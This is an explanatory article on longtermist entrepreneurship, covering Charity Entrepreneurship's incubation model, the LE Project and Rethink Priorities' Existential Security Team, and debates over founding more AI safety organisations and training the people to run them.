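# Longtermist entrepreneurship: founding new organisations for the long-term future

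## What longtermist entrepreneurship is and the model it borrowed

Longtermist entrepreneurship means founding new nonprofits, companies and projects to improve humanity's long-term future. The term comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Most longtermist projects aim to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. The most commonly cited dangers are advanced AI and engineered pandemics.

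Rebecca Kagan, Jade Leung and Ben Clifford, who ran the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project (LE Project) from April 2020 to May 2021, gave the term its working definition. Their retrospective, *What we learned from a year incubating longtermist entrepreneurship* (2021), describes it as creating organisations and projects "that are good for the long-term future of humanity". They included work on AI and biological risk, projects that help civilisation withstand disasters, and some "meta" projects, which build up the effective altruism or longtermist movements. Taken literally, the definition covers only projects that turn out well, which nobody can know when a project is founded. In practice, people apply the term to any project whose founders aim to benefit the long-term future.

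Redwood Research, a nonprofit that does technical research on AI safety, fits the definition. So does the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded to study large-scale risks. Training for Good, which has run AI-related fellowships, is a meta project because it supplies people to other organisations. The definition's limits are unclear, so any count of longtermist organisations depends on how the person counting interprets it. An1lam, a pseudonymous critic of the retrospective, thought that SpaceX, fusion startups and psychedelics research would all qualify, and Leung's reply did not address this.

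The Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, uses the label more narrowly. Its *Longtermist Entrepreneurship Fellowship* topic page covers a single programme, also called the LE Project. The general activity is covered on the *Charity incubation* page, which lists the fellowship and Charity Entrepreneurship as examples of incubators in the movement. Charity Entrepreneurship is a London organisation that helps people start charities, mostly in global health and animal welfare.

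Charity Entrepreneurship was only a loose model for longtermist entrepreneurship. A Forum editor once removed a link between the two topic pages because readers might infer a formal association, and the editor knew of none. The open proposals to copy Charity Entrepreneurship came after the LE Project had closed. Hallgren (2021), in *Field-specific LE (Longterm Entrepreneurship)*, suggested applying its structure and ideas to single fields such as AI safety.

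Both programmes are incubators, which help people start new organisations, often by supplying the idea, a co-founder and the first money. Accelerators help existing organisations grow. The best known is Y Combinator, which backed Dropbox and Airbnb when they were small, and people often propose a version of it for longtermism. But an accelerator needs enough young organisations to choose from. The LE Project team estimated that there were fewer than twenty longtermist startups in 2021, and thought the most promising could mostly find support already. They concluded that effort should go into starting new ones.

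### How Charity Entrepreneurship works

The incubation programme began in 2018. Its parent organisation renamed itself Ambitious Impact (AIM) in February 2024 and kept the name "Charity Entrepreneurship" for the programme. Co-founder Joey Savoie led the organisation until 1 December 2025, when Samantha Kagel became chief executive (Ambitious Impact, 2025).

Charity Entrepreneurship's staff usually choose the idea before they choose the founder, whereas in an ordinary startup the founder brings the idea. According to its *Become a charity entrepreneur* page, its researchers spend more than 5,000 hours a year looking for cost-effective, well-evidenced ways to address large problems. In a public question session, Charity Entrepreneurship (2022) said it had traditionally looked for ideas expected to do at least five times as much good per dollar as the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that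 hands out bed nets. The researchers also cap the time they spend at each stage and leave some questions for the founders to settle by experiment.

Charity Entrepreneurship then chooses participants. Its *Launch a charity that could transform animal welfare* page lists five stages for the round that starts in February 2027: a short written application, a three-hour test task, a recorded interview, another three-hour task and an hour-long conversation. Applicants need no background in the field. In *AMA with Ambitious Impact's Co-founder & CEO Joey Savoie*, Savoie (2025) said that the choice of co-founders predicts how a charity will do better than anything else the organisation can track, and that entrepreneurs have done well in the programme while academics have struggled.

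A typical cohort has 10 to 15 people. For about two months they train full-time in cost-effectiveness analysis, fundraising, strategy, and monitoring and evaluation, mostly online but with two weeks in London. They work on projects together, and based on that work, staff and participants decide who will found which organisation with whom. Each team then pitches to a network of donors. Mentoring and operational help continue after the launch.

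In one recent cohort, Charity Entrepreneurship introduced four new charities that had together secured $696,000, an average of $174,000 each. One of them, First Embrace, plans to open hospital wards in Kano State, Nigeria, where nurses will help mothers keep underweight newborns in skin-to-skin contact, a practice that more than twenty randomised trials support. Before opening a ward, its founders projected 156 lives saved in the first year, at $1,536 per life.

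The organisation's figures for 2025 and 2026 mostly agree on the basics. The programme lasts eight weeks, although the page for the 2027 round lists nine weeks plus three funded months of exploration. About 95% of projects get seed money. Recent grants range from $150,000 to $190,000, though in September 2025 Savoie cited an average of £100,000, which is somewhat lower. The organisation has launched just over 50 charities since 2018, up from 23 in October 2022. Its impact figures are less consistent. The charities serve 75 million people and 1 billion animals according to the home page, but 35 million people and 10 billion animals according to the 2026 programme page.

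Savoie also estimated in 2025 that about a third of the charities become leaders in their field, compared with perhaps a tenth of those started by other founders in the movement. This is a chief executive's impression of the organisation's own work, and Savoie conceded that part of the advantage is reputation, since some funders prefer an AIM charity to an identical one from elsewhere. A third is also well below the target in Savoie (2023), *EA organizations should have a transparent scope*, which was for 75% of a year's new charities to become field leaders. Still, AIM launched 50 charities in under a decade, far more than any longtermist incubator, so it is easy to see why longtermists wanted an incubator of their own.

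### What carries over poorly

Charity Entrepreneurship's method relies on measurable results at every step, from choosing the idea to deciding whether a young charity deserves more money. First Embrace, for example, can count the babies who leave its wards alive. A group trying to make an AI catastrophe less likely has no comparable measure, and if the catastrophe never happens, nobody can tell how much the group contributed.

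When Charity Entrepreneurship's staff researched health security, which includes protection against pandemics and is the closest they have come to longtermist work, they had to rely more on expert opinion, theory and case studies, as the organisation explained in 2022. They also found it harder to estimate how much good a charity would do. The value of a charity that prevents pandemics is roughly the chance of a pandemic, times the damage it would do, times the share of the risk that the charity removes. If each of the three could be wrong by a factor of ten, the answer could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. The team limited its estimates to the next 50 years because it was very sceptical that it could know the biggest risks beyond that. It was also less keen on projects such as refuges meant to help a small group of people survive a disaster, partly because nobody could measure their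 effect in the short or medium term. Even so, the staff reported that their research process had largely worked. The method can therefore be applied to longer-term problems, but it favours projects whose effects can be measured, and those are often not the ones longtermists care about most.

There are also fewer developed ideas to choose from. The LE Project team found plenty of lists of ideas, but almost no idea that was both worked out in detail and broadly supported. The experts they consulted mostly said that the best idea depended on who was available to carry it out, which doesn't suit a programme that chooses the idea before the founder very well.

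This objection has weakened since 2021, because Charity Entrepreneurship has begun to loosen that order. Ambitious Impact's *AIM's new approach to incubating for the animals*, a post from August 2026, explains that animal welfare has few well-evidenced interventions that others are not already pursuing. Founders in the 2027 round will therefore mostly receive a "frontier problem" and have three extra months to look for a solution. One such problem is how to get large Asian egg producers to determine the sex of embryos before hatching, so that they stop culling male chicks. An AI safety incubator could do the same, but it would have more trouble copying how AIM picks the problems. AIM still considers the strength of the evidence and the economics, and favours problems that funders, companies or consumers would pay to fix.

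Longtermist projects also carry downside risk, the chance that a new organisation does harm rather than merely failing. When a commercial startup collapses, its investors lose their stake. Kagan, Leung and Clifford thought a longtermist project could do at least as much harm as the good it aimed for. In biosecurity, for instance, a well-meant report can contain an information hazard, a true fact that would help someone build a weapon. Charity Entrepreneurship had given such hazards little or no weight in other areas. A botched attempt can also discourage later, better ones. Savoie said in 2025 that charities in general worry too much about doing harm, which is rare, and too little about wasting money, which is common. But that view draws on experience with vaccination reminders and farmed animals, so it is weak evidence about a field where one serious mistake could outweigh many successes.

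### Why it has stayed out of AI

Charity Entrepreneurship's launch post of June 2018 listed the "far future" among the areas it was considering for the following year. In October 2023, Yanni (2023) asked on the Forum, *Why isn't there a Charity Entrepreneurship program for AI Safety?*, on the intuition that the field had far more talented people than jobs. Savoie replied that the organisation was not short of money, had been offered funds for this many times, and did not expect to work on AI however much funding was available. Savoie added that others had tried, including the LE Project and the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Another reply mentioned Catalyze Impact, a new incubator for AI safety research groups.

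Elliot Davies, a commenter, suspected that these were not the real reasons and asked whether Savoie simply doubted that AI safety was important. Savoie answered that none of the staff, including Savoie, ranked AI as their top cause, and that their reasons clustered around "something close to epistemic scepticism". Davies objected that a cause can be important without being anyone's first choice, and asked again. The thread has no further answer from Savoie.

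Savoie's answer in a 2025 question session helps explain the phrase, though the question was about choosing causes in general. An expected-value model multiplies how good an outcome would be by how likely it is. Savoie discounts such models when they are uncertain, on the grounds that effects tend to shrink towards zero as evidence comes in. The usual argument for working on existential risk multiplies an enormous stake by a small change in probability, for which there is little direct evidence, so a rule like Savoie's discounts it more than almost any other argument. A longtermist would answer that the stakes are large enough to justify the work even after a heavy discount. This disagreement is about how to reason under uncertainty, so a bigger grant would not have resolved it.

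The dispute resumed in March 2024, when AIM announced Founding to Give, a programme for founders who pledge to donate half of what they make from selling their new companies. In *Ambitious Impact launches a for-profit accelerator*, Yanni complained that AIM had entered the crowded field of commercial startups before helping to build up AI safety. Yanni also made the more serious charge that insiders knew why longtermist startups were so hard to create but kept quiet because they were reluctant to shame those who had failed.

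The replies were mostly unsympathetic. One commenter wrote that AIM did not consider AI a priority and that no organisation has a duty to work on somebody else's favourite cause. Another pointed out that AIM's donors and staff had signed up knowing its focus. A third doubted the premise, arguing that new AI safety groups could find funding because Redwood Research had raised over $20 million in roughly its first two years.

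The commenters were right about duty. A practical consideration also supports them, since people who doubt a cause are poorly placed to pick its projects. The LE Project team had warned against an AI incubator whose leaders lack experience in AI. The charge of secrecy is weaker than it sounds, because that team had published a long account of its difficulties in 2021 and Savoie had linked to it in the 2023 reply. Savoie's 2023 post on scope said that an organisation should state plainly which causes it will cover but need not justify the choice, and Savoie's organisation had stated its position on AI. These points don't address Yanni's underlying worry that the field had too few organisations.

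The position appears to hold in 2026. The six cause areas on Charity Entrepreneurship's home page do not include AI. After the animal round, Ambitious Impact plans a round on health systems, livelihoods and economic growth for the second half of 2027. Baas and T.K. (2026), in *AIM's Founding to Give Program*, reported in June that AIM would run no further rounds of that programme, which provoked the second quarrel, for now. After two cohorts and 24 startups, it would concentrate on nonprofits. The schedule shows what AIM plans but not why. The 0% figure is also three years old, and the organisation has a new chief executive.

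So the work of incubating longtermist organisations fell to others. Among them, in order:

- LE Project, 2020–2021
- Existential Security Team (XST) at Rethink Priorities, 2023
- Catalyze Impact, from 2023
- Surplus, 2026

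## The case for founding many more organisations

Marius Hobbhahn (2023) shared Yanni's worry that AI safety had too few organisations, and had argued the point at length a month earlier in *There should be more AI safety orgs*. Hobbhahn had recently started Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and admitted that the post was "certainly biased". The post describes a much smaller field than today's, but later versions of the argument build on the same idea.

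### Able people with nowhere to work

Hobbhahn argued from job applications. The applicants to a hiring round Apollo had just opened could probably have staffed a handful of new organisations by themselves. Training programmes such as MATS, which pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, were also turning away people who could have contributed, as were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Hobbhahn guessed that there were 2 to 20 times as many able people as places. The lower figure covers people who could do useful work within a month of starting, and the higher one adds those who would need up to six months and a decent mentor.

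Hobbhahn acknowledged that he had no solid method for this estimate, only impressions from hiring and from talking to others who were hiring. It is probably too high, because a strong candidate rejected by five organisations can be counted five times. Still, even the low end of the range would mean that the field was turning away as many useful people as it took in.

Some of those people could work alone on a grant, but Hobbhahn considered that a stopgap. Few people with families or established careers will take the risk, and many work better in a team. Hobbhahn also thought that many engineers at ordinary technology companies would move into AI safety if an organisation had room for them.

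On this view, existing groups were growing too slowly. Hobbhahn estimated that 100 to 500 people worked full-time on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people and the Apollo programme about 400,000, so if alignment is as hard as those projects, the field would need to grow roughly a thousandfold. The comparison is loose, since most of the Manhattan Project's workers built and ran factories, but Hobbhahn used it to set a target for growth. The field would need to grow tenfold every five years if transformative AI arrives around 2040, or tenfold every two years if it arrives by 2033, which Hobbhahn thought more realistic. A handful of existing organisations could perhaps manage tenfold growth every four years, but much faster growth would probably require new ones.

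Hobbhahn also argued that little would be lost even if more than half of the new groups collapsed, because most of their staff would otherwise have worked outside the field or even on making AI more capable, and they could take their new skills to a more successful group. Hobbhahn therefore wanted funders to offer a "starter package" of $100,000 to $300,000 per person, so that teams of up to five could spend about a year trying to establish an organisation.

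This argument is more convincing for staff than for founders. Someone able to lead a research group could often get a good job at an existing one, so if their attempt fails, the field loses a year of their work. Hobbhahn partly conceded this by advising nearly everyone already at an AI safety organisation to stay there.

### Founders as multipliers

Two years later, *AI safety undervalues founders* (Kidd, 2025) turned from the shortage of places to the people who create them. The argument favours the kind of work Ryan Kidd does as co-director of MATS, a conflict of interest that Kidd declared. Kidd also described the post as "hot takes" with less evidence than Kidd would have liked.

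A researcher adds one person's work, whereas someone who starts a research group or a training programme adds some of the work of everyone who passes through it. One commenter argued that a new organisation would often not exist without its founder, while an existing organisation that hires someone gains only the difference between that person and the next-best applicant.

Yet founders in the field get less status and pay than researchers, and have a harder time getting into the offices where funders and senior people meet. Kidd traced this to effective altruism and the rationalist movement, which prize original thinking over building companies and organising people. Temperament also matters, because the caution and taste for theory that lead people to worry about AI don't usually lead them to start companies. Kidd wanted career advisers to treat founding as a separate career path, and funders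 to give examples of the organisations they would like to see. Another commenter replied that founding already carried plenty of status, at least for people whose projects seemed promising.

Kidd also wanted the field to grow 10 to 100 times larger within eight years. According to Kidd's later EA Forum version of the post, mentor applications to MATS grow by a factor of 2.2 a year and fellow applications by 1.8, while "deployed research talent" grows by only 1.25. The original version, on the forum LessWrong, gave a factor of 1.5 for mentors.

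To grow tenfold in eight years, the field would need to grow by about 33% a year (10^(1/8) ≈ 1.33). To grow a hundredfold, it would need about 78% a year (100^(1/8) ≈ 1.78). At 25% a year, it would grow only about sixfold (1.25⁸ ≈ 6), which falls short of both goals.

| Growth per year | Where the rate comes from | Growth over eight years | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | Kidd's figure for research talent | 6 times | 10.3 years |
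| 1.33 times | Kidd's lower goal | 10 times | 8 years |
| 1.78 times | Kidd's upper goal | 100 times | 4 years |
| 3.16 times | Hobbhahn's preferred pace | 10,000 times | 2 years |

Fellowship applications are growing at about the rate that the upper goal requires, so Kidd has some reason to think that a lack of organisations, rather than a lack of interest, is holding the field back. But the post does not explain how Kidd measured deployed talent, and applications can grow faster than the number of able applicants. *Kairos has raised $50M to build talent infrastructure for AI safety* (Kairos, 2026) gives an example from SPAR, a large research training programme run by the nonprofit Kairos. SPAR received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, but many more seemed weak than before, and the number of strong ones had risen more slowly.

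The arithmetic also doesn't show whether new or existing organisations should do the hiring. Growing a hundredfold in eight years is the same pace as growing tenfold every four years, which Hobbhahn thought a handful of existing organisations could handle.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, pressed this point in the comments. Habryka wrote that anyone who simply wants to scale the field could join a large organisation such as Anthropic or DeepMind, which can absorb a lot of talent, but thought that growing many of those organisations would do harm. Kidd answered that a great founder would grow the field more by starting a research group or training programme than by joining a large organisation. That may be true, but most people looking for work in AI safety are not founders, and large labs could still employ them. A better answer, at least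 in 2023, was Hobbhahn's point that the labs were rejecting these people.

### Ideas and mentors

More organisations would achieve little if the field had run out of good research agendas, meaning plans for connected research that a team can follow for years. Hobbhahn accepted that agendas and people able to lead them were scarce, but thought people could learn to lead research by trying. A new group could spend its first year repeating and extending other people's work, or doing projects that established groups wanted to hand over. Kidd thought there were already many promising agendas, including methods for keeping an untrusted AI under control. Kidd added that if ideas were the limit, that was a reason to try more of them.

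A commenter on Kidd's post gave a different reason for founding, which is to take on a problem that everyone else is neglecting. This fits badly with Hobbhahn's plan for beginners. On the commenter's view, a fifth company that evaluates AI models adds little, and people who want to extend existing work should do it inside an existing group. That advice is sensible if the group will take them on, but Hobbhahn complained that existing groups often turned people away.

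Mentors were scarce too. Hobbhahn thought this was because the best potential mentors worked at large labs, where they had good pay, computing power and strong colleagues, and little reason to take on beginners. New organisations would create posts in which more people could learn to supervise. Volunteer mentors have since become much easier to find. MATS accepted every mentor who applied for summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026, according to Kidd. But experienced supervisors are still hard to hire, and each new research group needs at least one, so founding more groups may worsen the shortage before easing it.

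### From researchers to generalists

By 2026 the supply of trained researchers had grown substantially. In April, Topaz, Agustín Covarrubias and colleagues at Kairos published *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists.* They expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to go through research fellowships that year, at least four times Hobbhahn's estimate of the full-time alignment workforce in 2023. About seven other fellowships, with around 300 fellows in total, trained people for non-research roles.

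They argued that the people now hardest to find are generalists (who run programmes, manage staff, recruit and make grants), founders, communicators and senior operations staff. Kidd has likewise said that the constraint on growth is a shortage of founders, grantmakers and field-builders, who bring others into a field and help them find work there.

The fellowship numbers are weak evidence for this. There are about seven or eight research fellows for every fellow in another role, but the post also reports a few thousand researchers and only a few hundred people in other roles, so training is no more skewed towards research than the jobs are. Hiring provides better evidence. The Kairos team reported that research vacancies attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies may draw hundreds of applications but often only zero to five people who meet the core requirements. These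 hiring figures come from the team's experience and anecdotes from other organisations, and the post also advertised the team's new programme.

If the team is right, there are more researchers to employ than in 2023, which strengthens the case for new organisations. But the field now lacks people to build and run those organisations, and funding more of them does not by itself produce such people.

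The new programme, the Generator Residency, tries to train them. Kairos runs it with Constellation, an AI safety centre in Berkeley. Over three months, residents receive a stipend, housing, a project budget and mentoring from experienced generalists. They spend the first few weeks writing and refining proposals and then carry one out. Afterwards, the organisers help them find jobs, turn their projects into new organisations or hand the projects to existing ones. The organisers aim for most residents who want a job to have a full-time one within a year.

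*What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* (2026) describes the first cohort's work. Seth Lifland and Jacob Brinton organised a three-day workshop for experienced professionals considering a move into AI safety. Manon Kempermann and Damin Curtis set up an eight-day course in Washington for technical people interested in policy. Bryan Sukidi built a database that lets organisations share information about promising applicants, with the applicants' consent. Matt Handzel became chief of staff at an organisation that Jeff Alstott was starting, and Sean Ahrens helped Constellation and MATS with their programmes for founders.

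Most of these projects help existing organisations or bring people into the field, and few would employ many researchers. But they give residents practice at running something, which the Kairos team said aspiring generalists lacked. It is too early to know how many residents will go on to found organisations.

People also disagree about whom to train. Several participants quoted in *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* thought that a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks to do most generalist jobs, whereas professional judgement and outside contacts take years to acquire. If so, a workshop like Lifland and Brinton's may fill senior posts faster than a residency for juniors. The Kairos team replies that jobs such as running programmes require a detailed understanding of the field and commitment to its mission, which outsiders often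 lack.

### Whether fast growth lowers quality

Some people in AI safety think that a small number of exceptional researchers will do most of the valuable work, so it matters little if others cannot find a place. Hobbhahn replied that nobody can reliably identify those researchers in advance, and that they achieve more with a team. The original argument could also justify stopping the field's growth at any size, whether 500 people or 10,000.

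A related fear is that newcomers will dilute the field. Kidd did not really understand this fear, because selective programmes can keep their standards high, forums can moderate weak posts, and funders can slow growth if it goes wrong. Even if the average researcher became somewhat worse, Kidd expected the field as a whole to achieve more. One commenter responded by citing "Eternal September", early internet users' name for the period after 1993 when newcomers arrived too quickly to learn the customs of Usenet discussion groups. A field that grows too fast may similarly lose its shared knowledge.

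Habryka objected that selection itself gets harder. People who want a field's money and prestige learn what its selectors look for, and those it rejects may turn against it and press for lower standards. Habryka pointed to the pressure on elite universities to relax admissions and inflate grades.

Kidd replied that the bar at MATS had risen with every programme for four years. The acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% counting only those who completed every stage of the application. Habryka thought this proved little, because the rate would be expected to fall if more people were trying to game the process, and only a rising rate would have counted against the theory. Habryka is right that the rate cannot settle the matter, since it falls whenever applications grow faster than places, regardless of who the extra applicants are.

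Kidd also cited improvements in mentors' ratings of fellows, job placements and scores on CodeSignal, a standardised coding test. Habryka suspected ratings had risen because MATS had added mentors who mainly wanted machine-learning skill, and claimed that half of recent fellows could not explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd rejected that claim but called Habryka's explanation of the ratings basically correct and thought the change was good. So they partly disagreed about what makes a good fellow. Someone who had attended both the fourth and eighth cohorts thought quality had slipped slightly, with fewer outstanding people but also fewer very weak ones.

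*Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* (2026), an unsigned analysis of MATS data, reports that mentors gave the sixth to ninth cohorts average ratings of 7.2, 7.3, 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10. These nearly flat ratings support neither Kidd's account of steady improvement nor Habryka's of steady decline, though the cohorts had different mentors and the rating method changed. A companion overview, *MATS fellow selection* (2026), found that CodeSignal scores predicted admission but had almost no relationship with mentors' later ratings of fellows, perhaps partly because admitted fellows' scores vary less than applicants' do. Even so, this finding weakens one of Kidd's three measures and gives Habryka's worry some support.

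### Judgement without a market

Habryka agreed with Kidd that many more people should found organisations, but disagreed about which people. Unlike a company, which eventually runs out of customers if it makes something useless, an AI safety nonprofit can survive for as long as it pleases its funders. Its founders therefore need their own understanding of the problem and their own ways of noticing mistakes. Habryka wanted them to develop that judgement, and demonstrate it, by writing publicly or by working for a substantial period under someone who had already done so.

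Without it, Habryka expected young founders to drift towards whatever sells, such as vaguely safety-related practice tasks that large labs use to train their models. Kidd knew of only two such startups from the AI safety community, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organisations that promote AI safety. Habryka replied that the business had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more such startups would follow within a year or two.

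Kidd agreed that founders should test their ideas on others, but thought they could do this without publishing original research. Another commenter sided more with Habryka and recommended getting experience in the field before founding an organisation. This commenter struggled to think of a successful organisation without at least one highly experienced co-founder. Someone asked whether Apollo had one when it started.

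Kidd noted that many successful founders do a lot of research themselves, including Hobbhahn, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood and Beth Barnes of METR, which evaluates AI models. Kidd took this as a sign that the field rewards technical prestige over building organisations. It could equally mean that running a good AI safety organisation requires a researcher's understanding of the problem. In that case, raising the status of founders would attract more candidates, but not many more who could do the job.

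## The case that capable founders are scarce: two incubators and their results

The view that few people could found a good longtermist organisation rests mainly on two attempts to find such people. Kagan, Leung and Clifford's LE Project searched across all of longtermism in 2020 and 2021. Rethink Priorities' Existential Security Team (XST) looked for people to start AI projects in 2023. Both teams later reported that they had launched little and had found fewer strong founders than they needed.

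### The LE Project

Kagan, Leung and Clifford spent their year on small experiments, intended more for learning than for launching organisations. Open Philanthropy, then the movement's largest funder, gave Leung $180,000 in February 2020 and another $500,000 in September. The team spent about $300,000 of the money it raised, including grants to participants, and put in about two staff-years of work.

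It began in June 2020 by surveying people who saw themselves as current or possible longtermist entrepreneurs. More than 250 replied. Most had shown some entrepreneurial inclination, but fewer than 25 had a strong record in both longtermism and entrepreneurship. The bar for longtermism was fairly low. The team later explained that it meant roughly a year or two of useful work in an area such as biosecurity or AI safety.

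Forty interviews in early 2021 produced a similar estimate of one to three dozen people with both kinds of experience. But most of the interviewees had also answered the survey, so the interviews add little independent confirmation. The team had promoted the survey only moderately and suspected that it had missed many people. The figure of 25 therefore counts only people who replied, and the size of the founder pool (the people both willing and able to start such organisations) is unknown.

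In autumn 2020 the team ran a ten-week fellowship for ten people, none of whom had committed to an idea beforehand. They spent an average of 16 hours a week finding and testing an idea, with weekly coaching, group meetings and introductions to advisers. They could then pitch to a panel of four for up to $100,000 in seed money.

| Stage of the fellowship | Number |
|---|---|
| Fellows who started | 10 |
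| Fellows who stayed | 9 |
| Founding teams (five individuals and two pairs) | 7 |
| Teams that applied for money | 5 |
| Teams that received an offer | 3 |
| Teams that clearly took up the offer | 1 |

The one clear acceptance came from Josh Jacobson, who received $53,000 for six months of research into practical ways to protect life and raise productivity, such as cleaning indoor air or preparing for earthquakes and nuclear war. This was one person's research project, not yet an organisation. The panel offered another team $30,000 to spend three months exploring ways to build the effective altruism movement. It offered a third applicant $16,000 to change careers instead of pursuing the venture they had pitched. Kagan, Leung and Clifford expected both to decline.

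The fellowship cost about $80,000, of which $50,000 was staff time and $30,000 was stipends. Staff and advisers spent about 1,300 hours on it. Ten fellows working 16 hours a week for ten weeks would put in 1,600 hours, so staff and advisers spent nearly 50 minutes for each hour a fellow worked.

The panel had more money to give but, according to the team, kept those two offers small because the applicants' plans were open-ended. Funders also didn't fully trust the fellows to make their ideas work alone, and preferred to fund them for a short period with frequent check-ins. The team conceded that its own enthusiasm had kept it from testing the limits of the fellows' expertise.

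A second trial, in spring 2021, started with the ideas. The team picked 15 from existing lists and looked for a "patron" for each, a respected member of the movement who could advise whoever took it on. It then approached 50 possible founders. Ninety per cent replied, and 24% (about a dozen people) applied to lead a project. The team had found at least some promising candidates for every idea, including those that needed specialised experience, which was better than it had expected.

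Yet only one of the 15 ideas reached the stage where a patron assessed candidates. Some patrons lost enthusiasm once they discussed their idea in detail. Other ideas had started as anything from a sentence to a few paragraphs and needed much more development, or more support than the team could promise when its own future was uncertain. In some cases the team concluded that the next step was a research project, or that nobody should try the idea for several years.

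The LE Project closed in May 2021 mainly because its staff left. One founder had taken an unexpected job offer the previous autumn, another chose graduate school, and the third did not want to carry on alone. One of them also doubted the programme's value, and the team acknowledged that some or all of them might have stayed if the work had looked more promising.

They still thought the field needed more organisations and that somebody should incubate them. They advised against another general longtermist incubator and wanted several specialised ones instead. One could launch medium-sized projects to build the movement, where they saw easy opportunities and enough people to take them. Others could each be led by people with experience in a single field, such as AI safety or biosecurity, and develop and launch ideas in that field.

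### The Existential Security Team

XST had spent 2022 looking for "megaprojects", longtermist projects that could use very large sums. It stopped after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major longtermist donor. In a plan from May 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023) set the team two main targets for its new work on entrepreneurship: five detailed project proposals by the end of June and one new project by the end of October. The team admitted it had little experience launching projects and would depend heavily on outside advice. In June it narrowed its search to AI, where it had found most of its best ideas and where growing public concern seemed to make progress easier.

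The team collected about 300 ideas, roughly four-fifths of them from other people. It judged them on their potential impact, cost, downside risk and neglectedness, and on how easily someone could pilot them, according to Rethink Priorities' *Existential Security Incubation*. Three researchers first spent about two minutes on each idea, then asked outside experts about the better ones and spent around half an hour on each of the top 30. This took about 100 hours in total. When Rethink Priorities published 20 of the remaining ideas that June, the team expected to drop about 40% of them after studying each for another five to ten hours.

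In his personal reflections that December, Ben Snodin, who led XST, wrote that the team had seriously considered 19 ideas, begun looking for founders for four, and found a founding team for one. This took about 2.5 staff-years from April to December. The team spent another 0.4 staff-years on an AI advocacy project that it had decided to run itself.

Snodin used these figures to estimate what a larger effort would achieve. If 2.5 staff-years produce one project, five people working for a year should produce about two. As Snodin said, this estimate is very rough, because it scales up from a single project that had not yet started. A team in its second year might work faster because it would already have methods and contacts. The estimate also counts all launched projects, some of which would presumably fail.

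XST came close to its launch target, missing it by about two months, but decided to stop looking for outside founders by default. Snodin gave three main reasons:

- **Money.** Funders set a higher bar than Snodin had expected, took longer to decide and were sceptical of incubation itself. Some doubted that the field most needed new projects, or that founders would do well with other people's ideas. They also questioned whether XST had the right experience and could find strong founders.
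- **The difficulty of AI projects.** Few of the projects involved a product or gave quick feedback, so ordinary startup experience was less useful. Founders needed knowledge of AI risk, contacts in the field and a strong motivation to reduce the danger, since a badly run project could do harm. XST, a team of generalists, knew less about AI than about some other risks.
- **Weaker founders than hoped.** In its most thorough search, the team met few candidates with the skills it wanted, such as a good knowledge of careers in US policy. The careers charity 80,000 Hours also had fewer compelling people to suggest than Snodin had expected.

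Snodin was least sure of the third reason, because XST had run only one full founder search. Snodin also mentioned, as a lesser problem, that ideas needed far more work than expected before the team could be confident in them. At least once, an area that had looked neglected turned out to be crowded, and the team often considered projects that an existing group could take on.

### What became of the launched project

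The one project with outside founders aimed to interest university students in AI risk and prepare them for careers in US policy. Its founders were Coby Joseph and Aishwarya Saxena, according to *Field building in universities for AI policy careers in the US*, a page on the charitable funding platform Manifund. Joseph had started a university-based nonprofit that raised $300,000 for charity over three years. Saxena was a lawyer with a background in climate and nuclear law who had worked at a legal software startup. They had never worked together, which the application listed as a risk.

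They were to design and run a pilot over four to six months from January 2024. Renan Araujo, a former member of XST, made a $25,000 grant through the platform for events and other expenses. Araujo was also helping to oversee the project and declared this conflict of interest. Rethink Priorities guaranteed up to $50,000 to cover the founders for as long as four months and was seeking money from Open Philanthropy for their salaries.

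There is little public record of the project after that, and Manifund has no report on how the pilot went. Rethink Priorities' *Seeking New Impactful Projects To Support in 2025* and its tax filing for 2024, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), both list work it supported in 2024, but neither mentions the project by its original description. Both lists include a Vista Institute for AI Policy, whose name would fit a later version of the project, but neither explains where the institute came from. It is therefore unclear whether XST's only outside launch lasted beyond its pilot.

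XST broke up. When asked about XST's disappearance from the staff list, Rethink Priorities wrote that the former members were working "under a new banner". At least two of them, Araujo and Jam Kraprayoon, had moved to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group that Rethink Priorities sponsored.

### Weak founders or unready ideas

Most of the ideas failed before anyone tested a founder, which weakens these results as evidence of a founder shortage. In the LE Project's matchmaking trial, 14 of 15 ideas stalled before a patron assessed any candidates. XST dropped all but four of its 300 ideas before looking for founders, and its one full search produced a team. If a shortage of founders had been the main obstacle, more projects should have reached the search stage and failed there.

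Only the fellowship let outsiders judge would-be founders directly. Of the seven teams, two never applied for funding. The panel rejected two others and steered another towards a career change. One team probably turned down the panel's money, and one accepted it. The panel was clearly unimpressed by some teams, but much of the attrition also came from fellows' own decisions. The fellows had started without an idea and had only about 160 hours each to find one.

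The two explanations are hard to separate completely. An unusually able founder can develop a vague idea, so an idea may remain undeveloped because nobody suitable has taken it on. When a commenter asked how many more promising AI projects were available, Snodin guessed that there were lots, given a well-suited and well-supported founding team, but added that this might be a high bar. One way to find out would be to pay promising people for a year to explore a field and develop their own projects. XST had hoped to try this with one or two "founders in residence", but could not easily raise money for such schemes.

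The terms on offer may also have kept good people away. The LE Project's stipends came to about $3,000 per fellow, or less than $20 an hour. XST's search paid more but offered little security. When Rethink Priorities (2023) advertised for founders that September, it offered $4,500 to $6,500 a month before tax for full-time work and guaranteed support only for a pilot. The founders would have to raise the money for any later work, and Rethink Priorities could not sponsor visas. Somebody with a senior job in Washington would have had to give up a lot to accept these terms. Snodin accepted that the lack of security might have deterred some of the most experienced candidates.

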